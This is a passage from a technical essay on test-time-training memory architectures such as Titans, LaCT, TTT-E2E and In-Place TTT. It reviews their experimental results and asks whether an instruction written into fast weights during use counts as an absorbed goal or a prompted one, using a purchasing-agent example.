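Titans scales every key to length 1, so if the memory is a single matrix, the size of the gradient is exactly twice the prediction error, the distance between the value and what the memory returned. Suppose the employee's instruction has an error of 0.2, and a garbled line in a scanned invoice has an error of 1.5. With equal step sizes, the garbled line changes the memory 7.5 times as much as the instruction does. In a deeper memory, this ratio also depends on the activity inside the network, but larger errors still tend to change the memory more.

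An error of 0.2 means the memory already returns something close to the right value, so a weak write is harmless unless the small remainder is the part that matters, which it may be. Suppose most instructions to purchasing agents are to find low prices, and the memory's learned starting weights already return something like that. If the value for "prefer low emissions" is only 0.2 away, that 0.2 is the entire difference between the two goals.

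The noise can also damage what the instruction wrote, as the invoice did in the two-token example. The noise causes a step 7.5 times as large as the instruction's, so an overlap of 0.13 between their keys (identical keys score 1) is enough for the noise to shift the agent's remembered preference as much as the instruction did.

In *Titans + MIRAS* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni describe the gradient as the equivalent of a signal that an input is "unexpected and important". They illustrate this with a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report. The picture is unexpected, but its importance depends on what the reader wants from the report, and the gradient contains no information about that. The same article acknowledges that squared-error losses make a model sensitive to outliers such as a typo. *It's All Connected* (2025) proposes the Huber loss instead, which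 stops the gradient from growing once the error passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the memory would write the noise in the example 2.5 times as strongly as the instruction, instead of 7.5 times, but the loss would still not account for the instruction's importance.

When the instruction arrives may also matter. Swamynathan (2026), in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, studied a related design that copies the most surprising tokens into a separate store. The store kept almost none of the items placed a tenth of the way into a text (0–1%), but about half or more of those in the middle of longer texts. Early in a text, the memory hasn't yet adapted, so every token is surprising and the important one doesn't stand out. Swamynathan suggests that Titans may share this bias, which would hurt its recall of an instruction given at the start of a session. However, the models tested had only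 15.8 million parameters, and the store selected tokens by comparing them with recent ones. Titans writes to its memory in proportion to the error itself, so it should record an early instruction strongly, along with everything around it.

One advantage of surprise-weighted storage for standing instructions is that it does not favour material just because it is recent. *On Memory* (2025) treats this as a drawback of using Titans in models that predict the next frame of a video, where the latest frames matter most. But a purchasing agent needs a memory that can put one old instruction ahead of thousands of recent invoices.

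### Can training teach the memory what matters?

Noise need not change the memory more than the instruction does, because the step size θ_t can differ between tokens. The outer loop trains the functions that produce θ_t, η_t and α_t, and they can respond to a token's content. If the model gives the instruction a θ_t more than 7.5 times that of the noise, the instruction changes the memory more. The outer loop also trains the projections, which determine the error, and the attention layer, whose output the memory stores, so training can outweigh the effect of surprise on the size of a write.

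This shows that the architecture can favour instructions, but not that training makes it do so. The original models learned to predict the next token in sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the outer loop was not directly trained to preserve an instruction for several hundred thousand tokens. X-Maze is a more favourable case, because following the instructions was the whole task. Even there, the successful memory kept its momentum high throughout the episode, which prolonged every write, not just those for the instructions. The forgetting gate also stayed higher than Waide and Lieck expected, since training did not require it to go lower once momentum was keeping the instructions in memory.

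If outer-loop training did teach the agent to write instructions strongly into memory, surprise would explain very little about why it prefers clean suppliers. Training would have taught the agent to treat instructions as important, much as it teaches an ordinary model to follow its prompt.

### What the designers count as task knowledge

Behrouz and colleagues describe the long-term memory as "contextual" because its output depends entirely on the context. They argue that knowledge of how to do a task needs parameters that do not depend on the input, and they assign this role to the persistent memory. By their classification, the employee's instruction would belong with the context, even though gradient descent had written it into weights. *ATLAS* prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test-time training", arguing that typically no learning or skill carries over once the memory is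 cleared. These authors judge the result by how long it lasts and whether it depends on the input, rather than by the learning rule that produced it.

The design also breaks the usual link between weights and permanence. The persistent vectors sit at the start of the sequence, where attention reads them like a prompt, although no user wrote them. The employee's instruction is stored in weights, but it disappears when the memory is cleared. Classifying goals by the kind of object that stores them would therefore label the instruction as trained and the persistent vectors as prompted, the reverse of how the designers see them.

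However, the persistent vectors probably hold little of the task knowledge. Removing them raised perplexity only from 27.01 to 27.63 and lowered accuracy on long texts only from 92.7% to 92.5%. Most of that knowledge must be in the model's other slow weights, such as the attention and projection weights.

### The original results and an independent rebuild

The largest models in the original paper had 760 million parameters. On Wikipedia text, the memory-as-context model reached a perplexity of 19.93, compared with 25.21 for a transformer and 24.17 for a model with TTT layers. The best competing hybrid, which combined Gated DeltaNet with attention, was slightly better at 19.88, but Titans scored 52.5% on common-sense questions, compared with 51.4% for the hybrid.

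Behrouz and colleagues also changed one component at a time in the memory module without attention. Its accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6% without the forgetting gate, to 87.1% without momentum, and to 85.3% with a single matrix in place of the deep memory. Tang and colleagues later found that deeper memories tended to hurt performance, so the benefit of depth evidently depends on the rest of the design.

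The Titans paper came without code. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the system for *Titans Revisited* and found that the original description did not specify several design choices, including whether predictions come from all segments or only the last one, and how many heads and layers the attention has. The original experiments also did not isolate the contribution of updating the memory during use.

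Di Nepi and colleagues' small version of Titans gave mixed results. On filling in missing words in news articles, it was about level with an ordinary transformer. On recommending films, it scored 0.437 on a measure of ranking quality, against 0.445 for an established system. Without the memory, its score fell to 0.342, but the memory helped mainly by offsetting the loss from cutting the input into short segments. On forecasting the temperatures of electrical transformers in a power grid, the memory alone did slightly better than two standard methods but did not match the published figures. The researchers attribute the shortfall partly to the limits of their lightweight implementation.

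Their last experiment bears most directly on goals. They froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from news articles through its inner loss. After 50 passes through the data, the model's scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training they slowly got worse. A likely reason is that the frozen projections no longer suited the changing memory. This counts against the idea that inner updates alone will gradually give a model new competence. It is weaker evidence about a single instruction, which the agent has to retain for one session rather than turn into a general skill. The slow weights may already contain the disposition needed to follow it.

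### One memory for all layers

In most of these designs, each layer that has a memory keeps its own. If layer 12 stores the employee's instruction, the record can influence that layer and the ones above it, but layer 3 cannot read it.

The language models of Cai and colleagues, introduced earlier for their chunked updates, remove this restriction. All layers read and write one shared set of fast weights, so at the next chunk a shallow layer can use what a deep layer has stored. To check for such connections in a trained 12-layer model, Cai and colleagues traced which earlier writes could affect what the first layer read in the eighth chunk. All 77 writes by deeper layers in the previous seven chunks could affect it, compared with none when each layer had its own memory.

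They also removed connections one at a time in a related model that draws an object from new angles, and found that the most important information moved between layers. Preventing layer 3 from reading what layer 8 had written reduced image quality by 0.69 decibels, while preventing any one layer from reading its own writes reduced it by at most 0.06 decibels.

The effect on language was much smaller. Freezing the shared memory at its starting state raised the average loss by about 0.008, on a loss of roughly 3. Most words in a book are predictable from the last few thousand tokens, so this average could hide a large effect on a few important ones. Retrieval on RULER was 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points better than with private memories, but beyond 32,000 tokens it fell to the level of a model with only an attention window. These results give no evidence that the shared memory would retain the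 purchasing instruction for a whole session.

If it did, the instruction would more plausibly be a state of the whole system, since the layers used to interpret a quotation and those used to choose a supplier could both draw on the same record. This would still need testing, and researchers could do so by letting each layer read only its own writes, as Cai and colleagues did in another experiment, and seeing whether the agent went back to buying on price. Cai and colleagues' main design also limits sharing, because each part of a layer reads only one of 48 or 96 blocks of the memory at a time, so two layers share a record directly only if they select the same block.

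However, wide access does not distinguish absorbed goals from prompted ones. While an instruction is in an ordinary transformer's attention window, every layer has its own keys and values for it and can use them. The shared memory adds a route from deep layers back to shallow ones, but someone who thinks a goal belongs to a system when many of its parts can use it would have to say the same of many prompted goals.

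## Replacing gradient descent with gradient ascent

A goal absorbed during inference resembles a trained one because gradient steps write it into weights. Gradient ascent reverses those steps, so each update moves the fast weights in the direction that raises the inner loss. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) found that reversing the updates doesn't ruin the layer, as long as the rest of the network trains with the reversed updates from the start. If the layer worked by fitting values to keys, these updates should ruin it, because they make the fit worse.

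### The experiments

Liu and colleagues used two families of models, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT, introduced in *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025), updates its fast weights in large chunks. Liu and colleagues trained it as a language model with 760 million parameters, and as a smaller model that takes two views of a scene and renders it from other angles. ViTTT, introduced in *ViT³* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025), classifies images. For each model, Liu and colleagues trained a new copy from scratch, reversing the sign of the fast-weight gradients during both training and use. In another set of models, they kept gradient descent but read the memory with each token's key instead of its query.

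| | Language model: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Descent, reading with keys | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

The inner loss rose under gradient ascent, as expected, but performance hardly changed. Some configurations did slightly better and others slightly worse, and these differences may be noise because each configuration has only one reported result.

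As mentioned earlier, extra inner steps lowered the inner loss but worsened performance in models trained in the usual way. This happened with both text and images. In the LaCT image model, also trained in the usual way, queries and keys formed separate clusters, so the layer reads its memory with inputs unlike those it was fitted to. Liu and colleagues conclude from all this that the inner loop does not memorise pairs of keys and values for later retrieval, and argue that it instead computes a form of *linear attention*.

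### One gradient step written as attention

Ordinary attention scales its match scores to add up to 1 before it blends the saved values, while linear attention uses the raw scores. With all vectors written as rows, linear attention's output for a query q is the sum of (q·k_i)v_i over the earlier tokens. The layer can add each product k_iᵀv_i to a single matrix as the token arrives and later multiply q by that matrix, so it doesn't have to keep the tokens separate.

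To see how a gradient step leads to the same formula, take a fast-weight network whose last layer is a matrix W with no added constant, or *bias*. Call everything before that layer φ, so that f(x) = φ(x)W. For a key k, the gradient of the inner loss with respect to W is φ(k)ᵀ times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output f(k). Let g be that derivative multiplied by −η, where η is the learning rate. One step of gradient descent gives

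W′ = W + φ(k)ᵀg

The same step also adjusts the weights inside φ, which becomes φ′. The output for a query q is now

o = φ′(q)(W + φ(k)ᵀg)

Writing q̂ for φ′(q), k̂ for φ(k), v̂ for g and S_0 for W turns this into

o = q̂(S_0 + k̂ᵀv̂)

This is linear attention over one token, plus a starting state. Each additional token adds its own k̂ᵀv̂ to the sum. Momentum, which Titans also uses, only changes the size of each v̂.

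On this account, extra inner steps hurt performance because they change the attention operation that the outer loop trained the network to use. Other experiments support this. When Han and colleagues trained classifiers with more inner passes from the start, accuracy rose slightly, from 78.9% with one pass to 79.1% with two and 79.2% with three, although training became unstable with four. In MesaNet, von Oswald and colleagues found that uniformly reducing the number of solver rounds at inference made predictions worse, especially late in a text.

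Liu and colleagues attribute the success of reading with keys to the change from φ to φ′, which lets the network represent the same key differently when it writes and when it reads. A simpler possible explanation is that a layer that reads with keys can still retrieve whatever earlier tokens stored under similar keys. For example, when processing a quotation for brackets, the layer would retrieve the employee's instruction if both had keys that represented choosing a supplier. Also, none of the three scores in the table measures recall of a particular early detail, so they could stay level even if that kind of recall changed.

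### Where the minus sign goes

LaCT and ViTTT use the *dot-product loss*, −f(k)·v, which falls as the memory's output f(k) aligns with the value v. Its derivative with respect to the output is −v, so v̂ is ηv under descent and −ηv under ascent. But the outer loop learns the matrix θ_V that produces the values. If it learns −θ_V instead, every value changes sign, which cancels the sign change from ascent.

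In the two-token example, the employee's instruction had the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1), which stood for low emissions. Suppose the memory is a single matrix that starts at zero, and η is 1. Under descent, the layer adds the product of key and value, so the memory returns (0, 1) for that key and the inner loss goes from 0 to −1. In a model trained with ascent, θ_V can produce the value (0, −1) instead. The layer then subtracts the product, so the memory still returns (0, 1), but the inner loss goes from 0 to 1. The two agents have the same fast weights and would buy the same brackets, even though their inner losses moved in opposite directions.

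Hu proves that the sign can cancel even if the values stay the same, by negating the starting weights of the memory's last layer and the matrix that reads the memory's output. The last-layer weights under ascent are then the negatives of those under descent at every step, and the outputs are identical. This doesn't guarantee that two separately trained models will find matching solutions, but equal performance after retraining cannot show that a layer has no memory, because both models may be running the same memory with opposite signs.

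The sign change cancels out only if the model is retrained. When Hu reversed the updates in two already trained TTT-Linear models, perplexity rose to 2,596 in the smaller one and 1,530 in the larger, compared with just over 50 when Hu only turned the updates off. The slow weights had learned to use outputs with the original sign. In the example, an agent whose θ_V still produced (0, 1) would store (0, −1), the opposite of the instruction.

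TTT-Linear also uses a squared-error loss, for which the cancellation is incomplete. Descent on squared error removes part of the old content at a key as it writes the new value. Ascent with the value's sign reversed still writes the right value, but it amplifies the old content. Under the plain version of the rule, with a key of length 1, each ascent write multiplies the old content at that key by 1 + η, whereas descent multiplies it by 1 − η.

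Hu tested how much this matters by training small classifiers from scratch with either gradient descent or gradient ascent in the inner loop. Each classifier received 12 labelled examples from eight classes and then classified a new one. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent. Random guessing would give 12.5%, so the outer loop had learned to use a rule that amplifies its own errors, but it couldn't fully compensate for the reversed direction.

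### The inner loss as something to pursue

In sense (a), the system's goal would be accurate key-value binding. But models trained with gradient ascent in the inner loop perform equally well, even though their updates move the fast weights away from accurate binding, as defined by the inner loss. This makes minimizing the inner loss a poor candidate for the system's goal.

The claim that a layer's goal is to lower its inner loss is informative only if the loss is fixed independently of the updates. Any change to a matrix is a gradient step on some loss, since one can always write down a function whose gradient points opposite to the change. If that were enough for a goal, every layer that adds to a matrix would have one. With the dot-product loss, for example, models that use gradient ascent are descending the same loss with all the values negated. But when the loss is fixed independently,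 the ascent result counts against the claim.

Comparisons between inner losses support the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues found that squared error and the dot product worked about equally well in language models, even though squared error gives the memory a definite target and the dot product can fall without limit. Absolute error did worse. In image classification, Han and colleagues measured accuracies of 79.2% for squared error, 78.9% for the dot product and 76.5% for absolute error.

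Han and colleagues trace the failure of absolute error to the outer loop. The gradient of absolute error depends only on whether each number in the output is too high or too low, not on how far off it is. A small change to θ_V therefore almost never changes the update, so the outer loop gets no signal about how to improve the values. Absolute error can be a reasonable measure of fit and still work badly for the outer loop. The nine-point gap in Hu's classifiers is also consistent with this explanation, since the choice of loss can affect the result even if minimizing that loss is not the goal.

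Ordinary training has no second loop that can compensate for a change of sign. In refusal training, for example, reversing the gradient steps would train the model towards the outputs that its developers wanted to prevent. The direction of the gradient steps therefore helps explain a trained goal, though it need not help explain an absorbed goal.

### Which parts of the rule make a difference

In 2024, Sun and colleagues proved two equivalences between test-time training and attention. The first applies to a memory that is a single matrix, starts at zero and takes every gradient at that starting point (*batch* gradient descent). With a squared-error loss and η equal to 1/2, this memory produces the same output as linear attention. Each step adds the product of value and key to the matrix, as the first step of the worked example did.

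The second theorem covers ordinary attention. It replaces the small trained model with a learner that has no weights, stores every example, and predicts by averaging the stored values, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. With an exponential measure of similarity, this learner is self-attention. If this counts as learning, an ordinary transformer also learns a prompted goal during use. Distinguishing absorbed goals from prompted ones then depends on gradient steps specifically, and in the case the first theorem describes, those steps are just addition.

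Most TTT layers are not that simple. In standard linear attention, a token's k̂ and v̂ come from that token's representation and the slow weights. In the formula derived above, φ changes with every step, so k̂ also depends on what the memory has already processed. With a squared-error loss, v̂ depends on the memory's contents too, because it is proportional to the error, not just the value. *Vision-TTT* (2026) makes this explicit for a matrix memory updated one token at a time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when φ changes, the output is no longer a simple weighted sum over past tokens. Their general theorem therefore describes an attention-like operation with history-dependent features, a much looser equivalence than the one Sun and colleagues proved.

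To find out how much LaCT's extra components contribute, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time, keeping each earlier change in place.

| Change | Language model: perplexity | New views: decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Original LaCT | 16.43 | 25.94 |
| Update only the last layer of the memory | 15.93 | 25.97 |
| Stop normalising the fast weights | 16.31 | 25.93 |
| Use a single matrix as the memory | 16.23 | 25.71 |
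| Use the same learning rate for every token | 16.12 | 25.70 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | Not applicable |
| Remove orthogonalisation, leaving plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 |

Plain linear attention is 0.37 worse in perplexity than the original and 0.87 worse than the best variant. Almost all of the decline comes in the final step. *Orthogonalisation* makes each update change the matrix about equally in all directions, instead of mostly in a few. The best variant leaves φ fixed during use, so the history-dependent features, if anything, made the language model worse. Fixing φ and dropping the normalisation also allowed the layer to process tokens in parallel, up to four times as fast.

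Sun and colleagues' own ablation, in models with 125 million parameters, gives a different impression of how much gradient descent adds. They started with the layer equivalent to linear attention and built it up into TTT-Linear.

| Configuration | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| TTT layer equivalent to linear attention | 15.23 |
| Learned starting weights | 15.27 |
| Normalisation and a residual connection inside the memory | 14.05 |
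| Mini-batches of 16 tokens instead of one batch | 12.35 |
| Learned learning rate | 11.99 |
| Surrounding network taken from Mamba | 11.09 |

The largest improvement, from 14.05 to 12.35, came from changing which weights the layer uses to compute its gradients. With batch updates, it computes every gradient in a text of 2,048 tokens at the starting weights, so the memory is always a single large step away from them. Updating in groups of 16 tokens gives 128 successive steps instead, and the gradients at each step can depend on what earlier steps stored.

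The two ablations are consistent because, with LaCT's dot-product loss and a fixed φ, the gradient for the last layer does not depend on W. The gradient is the same whether the layer computes it at the starting weights or at the latest ones. Most of LaCT's variants therefore could not have gained from the change that helped TTT-Linear most.

Later results are mixed on whether updates should take account of earlier writes. A memory based on LaCT found hidden items more often overall when it computed every update from its starting weights. Li and colleagues' breakdown shows that this advantage came entirely from one of three versions of the test, where accuracy was 91%, against 45% when updates took account of earlier writes. On the other two versions, taking account of earlier writes gave higher accuracy, 28% against 16% and 12% against 7%. For image classification, Han and colleagues found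 that splitting the tokens into four successive groups lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 78.1%. They suggest that successive updates suit text better than images because text has an order.

Other details of the update rule can matter far more than its sign. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* reports an experiment on a 1.3-billion-parameter model that sets momentum and forgetting separately for each token. Replacing these settings with one average per chunk reduced the model's success at finding a hidden item in 8,000 tokens from 95.4% to 6.8%. The purchasing agent may benefit much more from a rule that can retain the instruction while forgetting the text around it than from one that lowers the inner loss.

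### Limits of the equivalence

Liu and colleagues' theorems apply only to key-value binding with a linear, bias-free last layer. This excludes TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP in their published form, because both normalise the memory's output after the last matrix. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans and ATLAS, which meet the conditions, but they tested only LaCT and ViTTT. The ViTTT result is also less clear-cut than it looks, because Hu found from the code that the ascent option reverses the updates in only one of the memory's two branches and leaves the other on ordinary descent.

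The argument also doesn't apply to systems whose inner loss is the model's error in predicting the text, because the targets are the actual next words and the outer loop cannot reverse their sign.

### What the agent can still remember and do

In sense (b), the question is whether the fast weights hold a record of the employee's instruction. The derivation doesn't rule this out, because the instruction adds its own k̂ᵀv̂ to the sum under both ascent and descent. Such a sum is a classic model of memory. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the dot-product loss is the energy function of a Hopfield network, an early model of associative memory, and that gradient descent on this loss gives Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between things that occur together. Reducing a TTT layer to linear attention therefore gives a different account of how the layer remembers.

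Plain linear attention never erases anything, so the instruction's term stays at full strength, but this doesn't guarantee that the record stays usable. The model adds terms for several hundred thousand later tokens to the same state, and any token whose key overlaps with the instruction's key will distort what the agent retrieves.

Sense (c) concerns the agent's purchases, which depend on how the slow weights use the memory's output. Liu and colleagues measured predictions and images, not choices made over a long session, so their experiments leave this open. By symmetry, though, if a descent-trained agent keeps choosing the cleaner supplier because of its fast weights, an ascent-trained counterpart with matching outputs makes the same choices for the same reason. A choice of sign would then be the only basis for attributing an absorbed goal to one agent and not the other.

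People who think the learning rule matters could look instead at whether each update depends on the earlier ones. In a single layer of plain linear attention, an engineer who knew the instruction's k̂ᵀv̂ could subtract it and leave every other token's contribution intact, much like deleting one entry from standard attention's list of keys and values. This would not work in a layer that corrects its errors, because each later update was computed from a state that the instruction had already changed. Ordinary training has the same property, since subtracting one example's gradient from a finished model does not give the model that would have resulted from training without that example.

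By this standard, an instruction in an error-correcting memory is more like trained material than an instruction in plain linear attention is, even though both layers take gradient steps. The difference is one of degree, because in a transformer with many layers, later tokens have usually attended to the instruction before anyone deletes it, and their keys and values contain traces of it.

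## Continuing the original training during use: end-to-end test-time training

The outer loop can compensate for reversed gradient steps under key-value binding, but not when the inner targets are the next words of the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, introduces a model with such targets, TTT-E2E, which continues its pretraining on the document it is reading. It predicts each token and takes gradient steps on some of its ordinary layers to reduce the error. An instruction in the document therefore changes the weights through nearly the same rule and loss as the pretraining texts did. The main differences are that the change happens during use and that a reset undoes it.

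### How the model trains on its context

TTT-E2E is a standard transformer whose attention reaches back about 8,000 tokens. Each transformer block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and an *MLP*, a small network that then processes each token separately. The fast weights are the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks, or 8 of 32 in the largest model.

For each token x_t, the inner loss is the ordinary next-token loss:

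ℓ_t(W) = −log p(x_t | earlier tokens; W)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token before seeing it. After every batch of about 1,000 tokens, the model averages the gradients of these losses and takes one step:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η · (average of ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1}) over batch i)

A context of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 128 steps. The fast weights hold no information from a batch until it is complete, so the attention window has to cover at least one batch.

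Tandon and colleagues kept the attention layers fixed because updating them made the outer loop unstable. They also tested how many MLPs to update in a model with 24 blocks. The model fell behind full attention as the context grew when they updated one or three MLPs, but not when they updated six. Updating twelve did no better than updating six.

The resemblance to pretraining has limits. Each pretraining step for the largest model averaged over about a million tokens from many documents, while each inner step uses a thousand tokens from one document. A 20-token instruction makes up 2% of its inner batch and contributes to a single step. Developers also usually instil goals such as refusing dangerous requests after pretraining.

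### Starting weights prepared for updating

A simpler method is to pretrain the model normally and switch on the updates afterwards, as most work on dynamic evaluation does. Tandon and colleagues call this TTT-naive. Its outer loop minimises the average of ℓ_t(W_0), the loss of a model whose weights never change. The outer loop of TTT-E2E instead minimises the average of ℓ_t(W_{i−1}), the loss with the weights the model will have when it reaches each token. This objective favours starting weights from which a step on one part of a text helps the model predict the rest.

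They compared the two versions in a two-block transformer without attention, which could carry information from earlier tokens only through its updates. On texts of 128 tokens, TTT-naive did slightly better than the same network without updates, while TTT-E2E did almost as well as a transformer with full attention. Both took gradient steps on the same kind of loss, so the gap came from the starting weights. How much a model learns from an instruction can depend heavily on what the outer loop trained it for, even when the inner loop uses the loss from pretraining.

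Larger models can benefit without this preparation. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, updated the existing MLP weights of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. Training on human-written text lowered its loss on other human-written passages by 0.14 to 0.17 nats, depending on the learning rate. A *nat* is the unit of this loss, and a fall of one nat means that the model gives the actual next token about 2.7 times more probability on average. The updates used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, so the result doesn't show that TTT-naive's plain gradient steps would have worked as well.

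### What the updates keep and what they lose

The main experiments used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens and tested on books. As the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted the next token better than full attention by a steady margin, while Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and a model with key-value binding fell behind. TTT-E2E also processed a context of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention, because its computation per token doesn't grow with the context. In a smaller model, replacing key-value binding with next-token prediction as the inner loss lowered the prediction loss from 2.819 to 2.806.

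TTT-E2E's lead over full attention exists before the first update, so it is weaker evidence that the model absorbs information than it seems. Tandon and colleagues explain that the starting weights of TTT-E2E only have to suit the next batch, since later updates adapt them to what follows, whereas the weights of an ordinary transformer have to suit the whole text. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, point out that the lead stays about constant over the first 8,000 tokens instead of growing. They also estimate that the largest model's fast weights take up 1.29 gigabytes per session, about half the size of the keys and values for 8,000 tokens. TTT-E2E stores both, so in this comparison it uses about one and a half times as much memory as the ordinary transformer.

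Longer texts provide better evidence that the updates help. Unlike TTT-E2E, the same kind of transformer without updates falls steadily further behind full attention as the text gets longer. Luo and colleagues measured the contribution of the updates directly on eleven streams of human-written text and found that keeping them lowered the loss by 0.034 nats.

Recall of specific details is much worse. In one test, the model must read a long text and then repeat a pass key hidden in it. The second column of the table gives the share of each text that fits into the attention window.

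| Length of text | Share inside the window | Attention window only | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 tokens | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 tokens | 6% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E found the key about as often as it would have by finding only keys inside the window, so the fast weights apparently contributed nothing. On two harder versions with 128,000 tokens, it scored 5% and 3%, while full attention scored 86% and 64%. In the model with only an attention window, almost nothing from outside a single window got through in these tests, although 32 layers could in principle relay an instruction across more than 250,000 tokens. This result is relevant to the earlier worry that attention could relay an instruction from layer to layer across a long session.

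Tandon and colleagues attribute the loss of detail to compression, which leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. A pass key is irrelevant to the text around it, so remembering it does not help predict that text. The purchasing agent's instruction is much like the pass key if the employee mentions emissions once and nothing later reflects it. But if orders, emails and the agent's own notes keep reflecting the preference, a tendency to expect clean suppliers helps with prediction, and many gradient steps push in the same direction. This reasoning, which no experiment has tested, implies that a goal survives in the fast weights to the extent that later text reflects it.

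The method is also slow to train, because the outer loop computes gradients of gradients. At a context length of 8,000 tokens, which is used for most pretraining, training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention.

### From predicting an instruction to following it

Suppose a batch contains the employee's sentence "Prefer the supplier with the lowest emissions". The gradient step makes those words more probable in similar contexts, so the model gets better at predicting what this employee writes. That is progress towards sense (b), a record that someone gave the instruction, but not yet sense (c), a disposition to buy from cleaner suppliers. Similarly, a model that trains on a crime novel gets better at predicting the thief's plans, but that is no reason to think it will steal. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that next-token prediction as an inner loss improves memorisation but does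 less for other tasks, such as mathematical reasoning. This fits the idea that training on prediction produces a record more easily than it changes what the model can do.

A model that already follows instructions could act on the record. When an instruction is in the attention window, attention passes information about it to later layers, which training has shaped to make compliance more likely. If the updated MLPs produced similar information when the bracket quotations arrived, the rest of the network could use it in the same way.

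TTT-E2E restricts this route because its fast weights are all in the last quarter of the blocks, so the earlier blocks cannot use what those weights store while choosing the next token. The agent could get around this by writing "The employee wants low emissions" before it chooses, because every block would then process that sentence. But the sentence would also put the goal back into the attention window, so the agent would then be pursuing a prompted goal, and the fast weights would only have supplied the reminder. A test of absorbed goals would have to prevent the agent from writing such notes, or remove them.

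Training a model to predict instructions can change its behavior more broadly. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) examined fine-tuning in which the loss covered only the prompts, so no gradient step directly trained the model to give good answers. With a large and varied set of prompts, the models still improved notably over the originals on every benchmark except one, including at following instructions, plausibly because practice at predicting instructions strengthened abilities they already had from pretraining. But this is a general improvement from many prompts, and a model can get better at following instructions without adopting any of the ones it trained on.

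Nobody could run the purchasing test on the TTT-E2E models as published, because Tandon and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions. An agent built on one would first need instruction training, and the outer loop would have to keep the test-time updates working throughout.

### Adding updates to existing models

Another option is to start from a model that has already finished its pretraining. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use the last matrix of a model's existing MLPs as fast weights, in every sixth layer. After each chunk of text, the update is

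W ← W + ηV̂ᵀZ

where Z contains the MLP's internal activations, which serve as keys, and V̂ contains the targets. Each target is a learned blend of nearby tokens, meant to include information about what comes next. They prove, for a simplified case in which a pair of tokens recurs, that a next-token target makes the right continuation more probable, while a target that reconstructs the current token has almost no effect on it.

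After about 35 billion tokens of further training, Qwen3-4B with these updates scored 78.7% on RULER at 64,000 tokens and 77.0% at 128,000. With the same training but no updates, it scored 74.3% and 74.8%. At 4,000 tokens, the updates lowered its score slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 81.6% to 83.7% at 64,000 tokens.

In-Place TTT stores an instruction in the same matrix that holds knowledge from pretraining, but its updates resemble pretraining less than TTT-E2E's do. It uses the dot-product loss with learned targets, so the update from each chunk doesn't depend on the current matrix, and the updates add up. Within one layer, an engineer could therefore subtract the instruction's contribution, as in linear attention. This wouldn't work in TTT-E2E, where each gradient depends on the earlier steps. The two systems are therefore alike if a goal counts as trained because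 it is in pretrained weights, but they differ if the test is whether later updates build on earlier ones.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, published in June 2026, uses the same matrices but takes the model's internal representation of the next position as the target. It reports average RULER scores for four models at lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place TTT | Next-position target |
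|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8% | 49.9% | 51.8% | 59.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 70.6% | 62.9% | 62.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 71.4% |

In-Place TTT did worse than the released models here, but this doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues, because the further training covered only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens and lowered scores in three of the four models even without any updates. A separate experiment on Qwen3-4B varied only the target. At 16,000 tokens, the next-position target reached 82.4%, while three targets that blended several positions reached 68.9% to 73.3%. On 215 questions about real documents, the method raised accuracy from 25.6% to 31.2% for Llama and from 26.5% to 30.2% for Mistral.

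Despite its name, this method uses gradient steps only in the preceding training. At inference, it directly calculates the best-fitting change to each matrix, with a penalty on large changes. When the researchers instead applied the gradient step from training to the whole prompt at once, Llama's average score fell to 12.6%. Like MesaNet, the method fits weights to the text more closely than a gradient step does, so it is another hard case for the view that gradient descent is what makes a goal trained.

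It would also be a poor place to store the purchasing agent's instruction. The calculation uses at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt, so an instruction from several hundred thousand tokens earlier could affect the result only indirectly, through attention. The system also restores the original weights after each answer, whereas the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes test-time training as combining the persistence of training with the fine granularity of deployment.

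In-Place TTT also barely helped with questions about long chat histories. When Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Select-TTT*, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose only from 33.4% to 33.6%. The method stores every chunk with equal strength, and they suspected that irrelevant chunks were drowning out the relevant ones. When they used the known answers to strengthen the updates from relevant chunks, accuracy rose to 37.8%. Strengthening the updates from irrelevant chunks lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 29.6%.

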